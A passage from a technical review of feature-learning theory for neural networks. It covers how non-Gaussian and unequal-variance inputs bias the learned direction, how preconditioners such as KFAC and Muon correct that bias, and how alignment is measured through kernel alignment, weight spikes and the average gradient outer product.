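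Demir and Doğan also prove that a polynomial plus noise can replace the activation function without changing the limiting errors. This holds when the learning rate times the largest input variance grows as d^b, for almost all b between 0 and 1. The polynomial is linear when b is below 1/2, quadratic between 1/2 and 2/3, and cubic between 2/3 and 3/4. Like the larger steps that Moniri and colleagues studied, more widely spread data therefore make more of the activation's nonlinear part affect the errors. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, two components and ReLU labels, the network and the polynomial model had nearly the same errors.

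The researchers also compared the two models on pictures of clothes, with tasks such as telling T-shirts from trousers. A degree-limited polynomial again matched the network closely. However, the pictures came from an image generator trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the researchers centred them, rescaled them and added noise to meet the theorem's assumptions. The match supports the error calculation for data of roughly this form, but is weaker evidence for unprocessed photographs.

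### Directions that the inputs reveal

With rotationally symmetric inputs, labels are the only source of information about β*. Without that symmetry, a learner may find a special direction from the inputs alone. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which the inputs are Gaussian in every direction except one, v. Along v, each input is a random sign plus Gaussian noise. The inputs are then rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction, so v cannot be found from their variances.

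The shape of the distribution gives information about v. A projection onto a unit vector w mixes the non-Gaussian part along v with independent Gaussian parts, and its excess kurtosis is (w·v)⁴ times the excess kurtosis along v. When w·v = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻⁸. Finding v is therefore like learning a target with information exponent 4.

Ricci and colleagues make this comparison exact by rewriting averages over the non-Gaussian inputs as weighted averages over Gaussian ones. The weight is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under the two distributions. It depends only on x·v, so it takes the place of the label, and Hermite orthogonality applies again. The sample counts follow the familiar pattern:

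| Method | Samples needed to find v | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One large step of FastICA | d⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Online gradient descent | d³ | 10¹² |
| Online descent on a smoothed loss | d² | 10⁸ |

FastICA is the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis, which looks for the least Gaussian projections of a dataset. Its update subtracts two terms that Stein's identity would make equal for Gaussian inputs, so any difference comes from the non-Gaussian part. The smoothed method reaches d² only if it measures non-Gaussianity with the excess kurtosis or something similar. Smoothing does not help with the measures that FastICA normally uses.

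Natural images seem easier than this model. On small patches of ImageNet photographs, FastICA made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², where the theory predicts failure. Ricci and colleagues think the images' strong non-Gaussianity compensates for the algorithm's inefficiency. This explanation remains tentative because their measurements of the non-Gaussianity varied noticeably with patch size.

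They also tracked three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the first-layer projections rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as the edge-detecting filters typical of such networks appeared. Independent component analysis finds similar filters without labels, which makes it plausible that input structure guides early feature learning. However, these networks were also learning from labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two influences.

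A direction found this way is useful for prediction only if the labels depend on it. If v equals β*, the learner can reach a large overlap with β* without using any labels. But if β* is perpendicular to v, the input's projection onto v is independent of the label in this model, so a neuron aligned with v does not help predict the label.

### Data with adjustable cumulants

To study such effects more systematically, researchers need to control how far the inputs depart from a Gaussian. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, generate inputs by passing Gaussian vectors through a two-layer network whose activation is a sum of Hermite polynomials. Changing the coefficients in this sum changes the cumulants of the data, the first four of which are the mean, the variance, and measures of skewness and kurtosis. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the variance is zero.

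A polynomial of fixed degree in a Gaussian variable cannot match every choice of cumulants up to that degree, because its skewness is limited for a given variance. The paper overstates this control when it says that a polynomial with enough coefficients can match any such choice. Most coefficients also affect several cumulants at once. For example, raising the quadratic coefficient increases the variance as well as the skewness.

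In the main experiment, a network of 512 ReLU neurons learned to tell 128-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs from generated ones, using fresh examples at every step. The researchers tested it on this task and on a version that replaced the generated inputs with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance. Early in training, the network relied on the mean and covariance, which are the same in both versions. Later it also used the higher cumulants, which only the generated inputs have. The order was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts.

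This suggests that a Gaussian approximation may describe the start of training better than the later stages. But the task Üre and colleagues study has no hidden direction. The network has to recognise the input distribution itself, so the results show when it uses higher cumulants, but not whether those cumulants would speed up or delay the growth of an overlap with β*.

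## What happens when inputs vary more in some directions than in others?

Most of the earlier theorems assume that inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. Photographs, for instance, differ much more in overall brightness than in fine detail. Even exactly Gaussian inputs can violate the assumption. Chen and colleagues describe going beyond isotropic Gaussian inputs as an important direction for further work.

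The covariance matrix Σ describes how the inputs vary. For inputs with mean zero, its entry in row i and column j is the average of x_i x_j, and the variance of a projection x·w is wᵀΣw. If every direction has variance 1, Σ is the identity matrix I.

### The first step points along Σβ*

With unequal variances, the part of x perpendicular to β* can be correlated with x·β*, so it no longer cancels from the average of yx. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's identity becomes

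average of yx = (average of g′(x·β*)) · Σβ*.

Suppose two independent coordinates have variances 10 and 1, and β* = (0.71, 0.71), which is at 45 degrees to both axes. Then Σβ* = (7.1, 0.71), which is only 6 degrees from the first axis and 39 degrees from β* (a cosine of 0.77). Both coordinates have equal weight in the label, but the first dominates the average because it varies more. More data will not reduce the 39-degree angle. The bias disappears only if β* is an eigenvector of Σ, which here means it lies along one of the axes.

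Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, prove a high-dimensional version for a randomly drawn β*. The first gradient of a two-layer network is again nearly rank one, along Xᵀy/n. With many samples per dimension, the cosine between this vector and β* tends to

(mean of the variances) / (root mean square of the variances),

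where the variances are the eigenvalues of Σ. If half of them are 10 and half are 1, the result is 5.5/7.11, or 0.77 again. It equals 1 only if all the variances are the same. In simulations with 200 dimensions and 6,000 samples, half the variances were 1 + ε and half were 1 − ε. At ε = 0.9, the theory gives a cosine of 0.72 for that sample size and 0.74 for unlimited data.

For predictions on inputs of the same kind, the bias does less damage than the angle suggests. A neuron receives only the projection x·w, so what counts is how strongly this correlates with x·β*:

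wᵀΣβ* / √(wᵀΣw · β*ᵀΣβ*).

This weighted overlap equals the ordinary overlap when inputs are isotropic, and it replaces m in the earlier error formulas. In the two-coordinate example, it is 0.96 for a neuron along Σβ*, because the first coordinate dominates both projections. With ReLU labels, the best function of x·w leaves about 10% of the label variance unexplained. On new inputs with equal variances, the same neuron's weighted overlap would drop to 0.77, and the unexplained share would rise to about 47%.

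### Dividing out the covariance

A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns Σβ* back into β*. An existing optimiser called KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) does roughly this, because it keeps separate preconditioners for each layer, and one of them is the inverse covariance of the layer's inputs. In the simplified version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the first step moves the neurons along

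(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n,

where Σ̂ is the covariance of the training inputs. This is the ridge regression estimate of β*. Its overlap with β* tends to 1 as the number of samples per dimension grows and λ shrinks to zero. The correction needs plenty of data, since dividing by a small variance also magnifies the sampling noise in that direction.

Weaker corrections are also possible. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) studies preconditioners of the form Σ^p. With these, the first step points along Σ^(1+p)β* on average. In the two-coordinate example, the cosine between this direction and β* is 0.77 for p = 0, 0.89 for p = −1/2 and 1 for p = −1.

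One could instead whiten the inputs, transforming them so that their covariance is the identity matrix. Gradient descent then finds the right direction in the new coordinates, Σ^(1/2)β*. But if someone reuses the learned layer on inputs with a different covariance, whitening those inputs requires a different transformation, and the learned direction is then wrong for them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on linear networks with 100 input dimensions and 8 hidden directions. Batch normalisation, which approximately whitens the inputs, let a gradient method fit the training task, but the learned subspace did not approach the correct one. The subspace learned with KFAC did approach it. Several other optimisers also reached a low training loss while learning little of the subspace, and they did poorly on a new task that required the same hidden directions.

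### Later steps can correct the direction

The Σβ* bias affects the first step, and further training may remove it. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, follow this process in a two-layer linear network with small initial weights and labels x·β*. Their inputs come from the spiked covariance model, in which one direction θ has variance 1 + ρ and every other direction has variance 1. (The "spike" in the name is an eigenvalue of Σ, and has nothing to do with the weight matrix.)

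Training has two phases. The weights first grow along Σβ*, and the loss drops sharply. They then turn towards β*, and the loss falls more slowly. The speed of the first phase is proportional to the length of Σβ*, so this phase is faster when a high-variance direction lies close to the target. The second phase's speed depends on the input variance along the direction in which the weights still differ from β*.

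In their main example, ρ = 20 and θ·β* = 0.3. The ordinary overlap between Σβ* and β* is 0.44, but the weighted overlap is 0.84, so a predictor along Σβ* explains 71% of the label variance. Most of the fall in the loss therefore happens while the weights are still 64 degrees from β*. If θ is parallel or perpendicular to β*, there is no second phase, because Σβ* already points along β*.

This analysis assumes unlimited data and a linear network, for which β* gives the lowest loss. A nonlinear neuron can get stuck.

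### When the high-variance direction is the target

*Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* proves that a common training method can fail even when θ = β* and the inputs alone reveal the target direction. The method, spherical gradient flow, follows the average gradient of the squared loss while keeping the neuron's weight vector at length 1. The theorem covers a ReLU neuron, an information exponent k of at least 3, and values of ρ from a constant up to about d^((k−2)/(k−1)). With probability at least 0.99 over random starts, the overlap stays of order 1/√d however long training runs.

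The neuron's average squared output, a term in the squared loss, causes the problem. This term is the same for every direction on isotropic inputs, but here it grows as the neuron turns towards θ, which raises the loss and pushes the neuron back. For k = 4, ρ = 100 and d = 10,000, the push away from β* at a random start is about m/2, or 0.005, while the pull towards β* is only of order (√ρ · m)³, or 0.001. More data cannot fix this, because the flow already uses the average gradient.

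Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, fixes this by keeping the average squared output constant. Progress then depends on the weighted overlap. With θ = β* and ρ = 100, the high-variance direction now shortens the search, because a random start in 10,000 dimensions has a weighted overlap of about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

If the flow also uses the preconditioner Σ⁻¹, about d/m₀^(2(k−1)) samples are enough, where m₀ is the weighted overlap at the start. The value of m₀ depends on the strength ρ and on the closeness A, the absolute value of θ·β*:

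| Strength ρ | Weighted overlap at the start | Samples | Example with k = 4, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/A | 1/√d | d^k | 10¹⁶ (ρ = 10, A = 0.01) |
| 1/A to 1/A² | ρA/√d | d^k/(ρA)^(2(k−1)) | 10¹⁰ (ρ = 1,000, A = 0.01) |
| 1/A² to d | √(ρ/d) | d^k/ρ^(k−1) | 10⁷ (ρ = 1,000, A = 0.5) |

In the middle row, θ is no closer to β* than a random vector, but it still cuts the count by a factor of a million. Without the preconditioner, the counts are about ρ² times larger, which cancels the whole saving in that row. These counts are upper bounds, so a larger one does not prove that learning is harder. For ReLU neurons, the theorem also assumes about n² unlabelled inputs for estimating Σ.

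A learner can estimate θ from unlabelled inputs and start there instead of at a random vector. If A is a constant, the preconditioned flow then needs only about d samples, whatever the information exponent.

Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) show in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* that plain online SGD can exploit the same structure without estimating Σ. They train one ReLU neuron on the correlation loss and leave the length of its weight vector free. They contrast their result with spherical training, but the loss differs as well. The correlation loss has no term for the average squared output, so the push that traps the spherical flow is absent.

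For k ≥ 3, SGD achieves weak recovery after about

(sum of all the variances / variance along β*) · m₀^(−2(k−2))

samples, apart from a slowly growing factor. The fraction acts as an effective dimension. With θ = β*, ρ = 100, k = 4 and d = 10,000, it is about 100, and the total is about a million samples, instead of a trillion on isotropic inputs. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi describe their bound as generally weaker than the one for the normalised flow, but their formula gives the smaller number here, since the preconditioned flow's bound is 10¹⁰.

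They also ran SGD on the link z² − 1 in 1,000 dimensions with 40,000 samples. It learned much faster with ρ = 6 along β* than on isotropic inputs. The theorem requires the variance along β* to be a constant fraction of the largest variance. When the variance along β* is much smaller than the largest, the inputs carry little signal about β*, and they suggest estimating Σ and correcting for it.

### When the high-variance direction is irrelevant

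A direction with enough variance can take over the gradient even if the labels do not depend on it. Sonthalia and colleagues study this on ill-conditioned data, meaning that the largest variance is many times the smallest. Besides θ, their inputs have many directions whose variances decay towards zero. For smooth activations and a decay that is not too fast, the form of the first gradient depends on the standard deviation along θ:

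- Below about n^(1/4), which is 10 for n = 10,000, the gradient is close to rank one. It points along the average input weighted by the network's errors, as on isotropic data.
- Between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2), θ can appear as a second direction.
- Above n^(1/2), or 100 in this example, θ dominates.

The second direction appears because each neuron's slope σ′(w_i·x) now varies strongly with the input's position along θ, so the average slope is no longer a good approximation.

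The balance also depends on the activation function and the training method. ReLU weakens the error-driven part compared with smooth activations. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs strengthens that part, while penalising the output's sensitivity to the first-layer weights favours θ. In one simulation with a θ of intermediate strength, the gradient switched from the error-driven direction to θ during training. The switch was not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly throughout.

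Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, follow the consequences over many steps. They study phase retrieval, where the labels are (x·β*)² plus noise, and take θ to be perpendicular to β*. The network sums the squares of its neurons' projections, so its output is xᵀMx, where M is the sum of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ. M should become β*β*ᵀ.

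When M starts small, gradient descent multiplies each part of it at its own rate. The rates are proportional to 24 for the part along β*, 8(1 + ρ) for the part along θ, and 8 for the rest. With ρ = 10, the value for the irrelevant direction θ is 88, so the part along θ grows more than three times as fast as the part along the relevant direction β*, and the alignment of M with β*β*ᵀ falls.

The weights initially grow along θ because the average label is 1, while the untrained network's outputs are close to 0. Increasing the weights along θ raises the outputs fastest. By the same equations, subtracting the average label before training would remove this initial growth, although the researchers do not test this.

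They instead use spectral gradient descent, which keeps the singular vectors of the gradient matrix but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. It is an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser for large networks. It omits momentum and does exactly the matrix calculation that Muon approximates. The lengths of the weights along β*, along θ and in the remaining directions then grow equally fast. Growth along θ soon stops, at a level of order 1/(1 + ρ) in M, while the part along β* keeps growing to a constant size.

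In theory, both methods end up aligned, given unlimited data and a small enough step size. The proven bounds on the number of steps are about √(d + ρ) for spectral descent and ρ log d for ordinary descent. Ignoring constants, the spectral bound is smaller only when ρ exceeds about √d/log d, which is about 11 when d = 10,000. In simulations with 300 dimensions and 1,000 steps, when ρ was large, ordinary descent failed to align at moderately large step sizes, whereas spectral descent succeeded.

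Another simulation used input variances that decay as a power law and placed β* among the low-variance directions. Under ordinary descent, the learned weights stayed nearly perpendicular to β*. Under spectral descent, their alignment with β* dipped and then rose well above that of ordinary descent, although the loss remained erratic and did not clearly fall.

Spectral descent does not remove the Σβ* bias in general. If the gradient has essentially one direction, as in the first step on a target with a linear part, changing its singular value leaves that direction unchanged. In the quadratic model of *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026), the updates of both gradient descent and Muon likewise still contain the matrix of average input products. With many outputs and large batches, Muon can correct part of the bias. Paquette, Marshall and Benigni (2026), in *Phases of Muon*, find that it then acts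 like a square-root preconditioner, comparable to p = −1/2 above. With small batches, it fails to resolve the low-variance directions.

### Low test error with a poorly learned direction

Unequal variance helps a neuron learn the hidden direction β* when the label depends mainly on high-variance directions and the training method keeps large outputs from pushing the neuron away from β*. It hinders learning when β* lies among the low-variance directions. It also makes test error an unreliable guide to the overlap between the learned weights and β*.

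Watanabe and colleagues derive the test error of their linear network when there are fewer samples than dimensions and no label noise. With three dimensions per sample and ρ = 20, the error is 67% of the label variance if θ is perpendicular to β*, the same as on isotropic inputs. It falls to 22% at a closeness of 0.3, 9% at 0.5, and 1% at a closeness of 1.

Much of this gain is possible without learning β*. A predictor that used only the projection onto θ would have an error of 12.5% at a closeness of 0.5, although its overlap with β* would be 0.5. If the variances later became equal, even the best multiple of that projection would leave 75% of the label variance unexplained.

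Strongly unequal variances also make the usual comparison with fixed features less informative. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* cites a 2023 companion paper by Ba and colleagues, which proves that when θ equals β*, a number of samples proportional to d can be enough for both kernel regression and a two-layer network. On such data, a network may beat the best linear predictor without having learned anything in its first layer. A fair test would compare the network with a kernel method trained on the same inputs.

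## Can alignment be measured in deeper networks and on real data?

Nobody knows a β* for tasks such as recognising faces or answering exam questions, and one may not exist, because the labels need not depend on a few fixed directions in the input. Researchers instead compare a hidden layer's kernel with the labels, look for spikes in the trained weights, or compute which input directions change the network's output.

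These measures can rise even if the network predicts badly on new data. A large network can fit random labels, and its weights and hidden layers then adapt to them. A finding on real data therefore supports the theory only if random labels would have given a different result, or if changing the features changes the test error.

### Matching the hidden layer to the labels

The kernel alignment defined earlier, yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²), is the cosine between the hidden-layer kernel K and the matrix of label products yyᵀ, both treated as vectors, when ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification* (2026) gives this version for two classes labelled 1 and −1, where an entry of yyᵀ is 1 if the two examples share a class and −1 otherwise.

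In a single-index model, suppose every neuron points along β* and computes the same function φ. If φ(z) and the label both average to zero, the alignment on a large sample is the squared correlation between φ(z) and the label. The alignment is 0.6 for linear neurons when the label is z³, and it reaches 1 only if φ is proportional to the link function.

The idea that a kernel aligned with the labels generalises better dates from 2001. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) points out that the original measure did not include an analysis of how the kernel's individual eigenvectors affect generalisation. That analysis matters because a badly aligned kernel can still predict well. For the label x·β* and a large sample, the linear kernel, which is the inner product of two inputs, has an alignment of about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Regression with this kernel still learns the label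 exactly, given enough data. The alignment is low because the kernel gives equal weight to d directions and the label uses only one.

### One gradient step in a deep linear network

In October 2026, Bhandarkar and Hanin worked out how one gradient step changes this kernel at every layer of a deep network. Their network has no activation functions, so it computes only linear functions of the input. The step updates all layers at once, starting from random weights. The width goes to infinity first, and then n and d grow at a fixed ratio, with fewer samples than dimensions. The inputs x are Gaussian with the spiked covariance described earlier, so their variance is 1 + ρ along θ and 1 in every orthogonal direction. The label is x·β* plus Gaussian noise.

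Before the step, every layer has the kernel K₀ = XXᵀ/d. After it, layer ℓ has

K₀ + (η²s_ℓ/n²) · K₀yyᵀK₀, where s_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The added matrix has rank one. The vector K₀y is proportional to the inputs' projections onto Xᵀy/n, the direction that a two-layer network learns in its first step. Every layer therefore gains a spike in the same direction, but its strength s_ℓ grows with depth, from 1 in the first layer to 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth.

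Bhandarkar and Hanin then fit a ridge regression with the new kernel on the same training data. Its predictions are the old kernel's predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so the step undoes some of the shrinkage from the ridge penalty but does not improve the predictor's direction. The constant is exactly 1 without a penalty, and with one it stays close to 1 unless η²s_ℓ is at least of order d.

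Whether this rescaling helps depends on the inputs. As noted earlier, the step cannot beat well-tuned ridge regression if they are isotropic, and the same holds if θ is perpendicular to β*. Write ψ for n/d, A for the closeness |θ·β*| and σ² for the noise variance. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the step can lower the best achievable error when

(1 + ρψ)² / (ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − ψ)²) < A²/σ² < (1 + ρψ)³ / (ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − ψ)³).

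The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For ψ = 0.5 and ρ = 10, the bounds are 1.3 and 15.7. With A = 0.6 and σ² = 0.25, the ratio is 1.44, just above the lower bound. Taking η²s_ℓ = 10d, the formulas give a lowest test error of about 0.540 without the step and 0.513 after it, a reduction of only about 5%. For comparison, the noiseless label has variance 4.6.

The same kernel formula also applies to random labels. The table gives approximate kernel–label alignments for isotropic inputs with 500 samples, 1,000 dimensions and the same step strength. The labels have variance 1.25 in both rows.

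| Labels | Before the step | After, on training data | After, on 500 new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·β* plus noise | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Even with random labels, alignment rises steeply on the training data, because Xᵀy/n is built from the training labels. There is no such rise on new examples, so researchers who measure kernel alignment on real data should use held-out examples. But a rise in held-out alignment does not by itself show better generalisation. In the first row, held-out alignment triples even though the inputs are isotropic and the step cannot improve on well-tuned ridge regression.

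These error results apply only to linear networks. In the nonlinear networks that Ba and colleagues studied, a large first step can help even with isotropic inputs.

### Spikes in trained weights

A p × q matrix with independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation s has almost all its singular values below s(√p + √q). In a trained matrix, researchers count the singular values above that threshold as spikes. For a single-index target with a linear part, a large enough first training step produces one spike, whose direction overlaps with β*. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) derives the spectrum after more steps, for very wide nonlinear networks and for deep linear ones, and shows that several spikes can emerge.

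A spike can also come from noise alone, as the analysis of the first step showed. In the worked example with tanh neurons and a ReLU target, shuffling the labels among the inputs raises the step-size threshold for a spike from 2.7 to 4.7, but a step above 4.7 still produces one.

Theoretical models also differ on how the number of spikes relates to test error. In the attention model of *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025), the spikes are features of the target that the network has learned, the bulk is noise from the finite sample, and recovering more spikes lowers the error. In one regime described in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025), more data produces more spikes while the bulk dominates the error.

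*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) tests real language models by deleting parts of the spectrum of their attention weights. Removing the spikes can make a model's performance collapse, while removing the bulk lowers its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by 6 to 13 points.

The collapse shows that the models depend on the spikes, but not that the spikes generalise. A network that had memorised random labels would presumably also do worse on its training set without its largest learned components. The loss from removing the bulk suggests that the bulk is not only noise. This may be because trained weight matrices often have heavy-tailed spectra, so a threshold designed for purely random matrices can leave learned structure in the bulk.

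### The average gradient outer product

The third substitute looks at the function that the network computes. The gradient ∇f(x) shows how the output changes as each input coordinate changes. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the d × d matrix

G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

For a unit vector u, uᵀGu is the average squared rate at which the output changes along u, so the top eigenvector is the direction to which the output is most sensitive. If f is exactly the single-index function g(x·β*), its gradient is g′(x·β*)β*, and on a large sample

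G = (average of g′(z)²) · β*β*ᵀ.

The only non-zero eigenvalue belongs to β*. For Gaussian inputs it is 0.5 for ReLU and 18 for z³ − 3z, so unlike the first gradient step, the AGOP can detect targets with no linear part. But the AGOP requires a predictor that has already learned something. According to *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024), the AGOP of a learned predictor comes to resemble the target's with surprisingly few samples.

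In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed that training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP in every layer. Here W is the layer's weight matrix, and the gradients are taken with respect to the layer's input. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. After they subtracted the initial weights, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting smiles or neckties, the first-layer correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2024.

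These correlations are compatible with the theory of alignment but give it little support, because both matrices come from the same network. If the network computes f(x) = F(Wx), the chain rule gives

G = WᵀMW,

where M is the average of ∇F∇Fᵀ. The AGOP therefore contains only directions that W already contains, and if M is close to a multiple of the identity, G is automatically close to a multiple of WᵀW. The true labels appear nowhere in this argument.

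Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that in a linear network with L layers, the first layer's WᵀW equals G^(1/L) at initialisation and throughout training. The proof assumes gradient flow and initial weights balanced between the layers. It does not use any property of the labels, so the equality would hold for random labels too.

For nonlinear networks, the relation can fail even when the fit is perfect. For example, two neurons, one along each axis, compute the target ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) exactly, and WᵀW is the identity matrix. If the inputs are spread equally over the four quadrants, the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, so no power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP without changing the network's predictions.

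Tansley and colleagues also show that matching the target's AGOP is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. A predictor equal to the target plus a large constant has the same AGOP as the target but predicts badly. Conversely, suppose the target is x₂ + cos(100x₁)/10, with x₁ uniform between −π and π. The predictor x₂ has an average absolute error below 0.1, but the cosine similarity between its AGOP and the target's is only 0.02, because the missing term is small but has steep slopes.

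Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the proposed proportionality with an identity that they can prove. If training with weight decay λ has reached a point where the gradient with respect to W is zero, then

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i (∇_h ℓ_i) h_iᵀ,

where h_i is the layer's input for example i and ℓ_i is the loss on that example. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side generally matched the trained weights better than the AGOP did. On a dataset that they built to separate the two, its cosine with WᵀW was 0.994, while the AGOP's was below 0.068. But the identity holds wherever the gradient vanishes, including in a network that has fitted random labels. For most of training on CIFAR-10 its correlation with the weights was low, so it says little about how features develop.

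The AGOP can also point exactly at β* when the neurons do not. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis et al., November 2026) studies ReLU networks that learn the linear label x·β*. Two opposite neurons can combine into a linear function, since ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x) = u·x. If two such pairs have directions u₁ and u₂ at 60 degrees on either side of β*, then u₁ + u₂ = β*, and the four neurons together compute the label exactly. The test error is zero and the AGOP is β*β*ᵀ, although each neuron's overlap with β* is only 0.5 in absolute value.

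A network can thus predict well without aligned neurons, but training may still align them. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that when SGD trains both layers from small initial weights, every neuron comes close to β* or −β* before the network fits the labels. This happened in all 60 runs of simulations with 20 dimensions and 4, 16 or 64 neurons. The loss alone does not guarantee alignment, because the gradient is zero at any exact fit, so training would stay there even if the neurons were unaligned.

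### Imposing and removing features

Interventions provide better evidence than correlations, and some experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues intervene by preventing feature learning. They trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, but froze the first layer of one at random weights. Both networks fitted the training data equally well, but the one with a trained first layer had a much lower test error, and its weights had concentrated on the pixels where glasses appear. This supports the claim that learned features improve generalisation. It does not show that the direction of the weights caused the improvement, because freezing the first layer also stops training from adjusting most of the network's weights.

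A second experiment better isolates the effect of the choice of features. The researchers kept only the 2% of pixel values to which a trained first layer gave the most weight, set the rest to a constant and trained a new network from a random start. Accuracy rose on many of the face tasks. Only the choice of pixels carried over from the old network, so that choice must have caused the improvement.

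The same group also gave learned features to a method that normally has none. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel predictor, computes its AGOP, stretches the inputs along the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive, and repeats. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared versions of this method on 120 tabular datasets:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | 83.71% |
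| Kernel with AGOP features | 85.10% |
| Kernel with features from their identity | 85.22% |

All three methods use the same basic kernel, so the gain of about 1.4 points comes from adapting it to the labels. This is the most direct support from real data for the claim that learned directions improve predictions. The last two rows are nearly tied, so the result does not favour the AGOP in particular.

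On synthetic data, researchers know the target direction β* and can build it into a model. Lobo and colleagues built it into a kernel, which they tested in 300 dimensions on the link function 2z² + 3z + 4 sin(2z). As the sample grew, the error of an ordinary two-layer ReLU network approached the kernel's, as one would expect if the network were learning the direction.

A kernel machine can also find hidden directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that for multi-index targets, the AGOP of a single kernel fit can identify these directions even when the fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target. This still requires a large enough sample. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) show that for quadratic multi-index targets, the share of the AGOP-transformed features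 that lies in the hidden subspace vanishes when the sample size n is much smaller than d².

Their own method selects features from the labels directly, one layer at a time. With centred labels and z for the current layer's output, it computes

C = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z_i z_iᵀ,

keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, and passes the projections onto them through a random nonlinear layer. For Gaussian inputs and the single-index label (x·β*)² − 1, the first layer's C tends to 2β*β*ᵀ, so its top eigenvector is β*. The procedure approximates gradient descent from very small initial weights.

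On a version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and vehicles, it had a lower test error than layer-by-layer gradient descent when data and training steps were scarce. The overlaps of individual eigenvectors also rose near the sample sizes that the theory predicted. Because that prediction could have failed, its success supports the theory more strongly than a correlation between two matrices from one trained network would. The evidence for gradient descent itself is indirect, because the experiment replaces it with a simplified procedure. The earlier CIFAR experiments by Yeom and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning under gradient descent but measured accuracy, not alignment.

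Features that predict well on a dataset may still be the wrong ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs, and it reached 90.79% test accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test picture with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points. The AGOP had correctly shown what the network relied on. Eyes and lipstick are correlated in these photographs, so the network could score well on the test set by using the eyes, but it would probably do much worse on pictures without that correlation.
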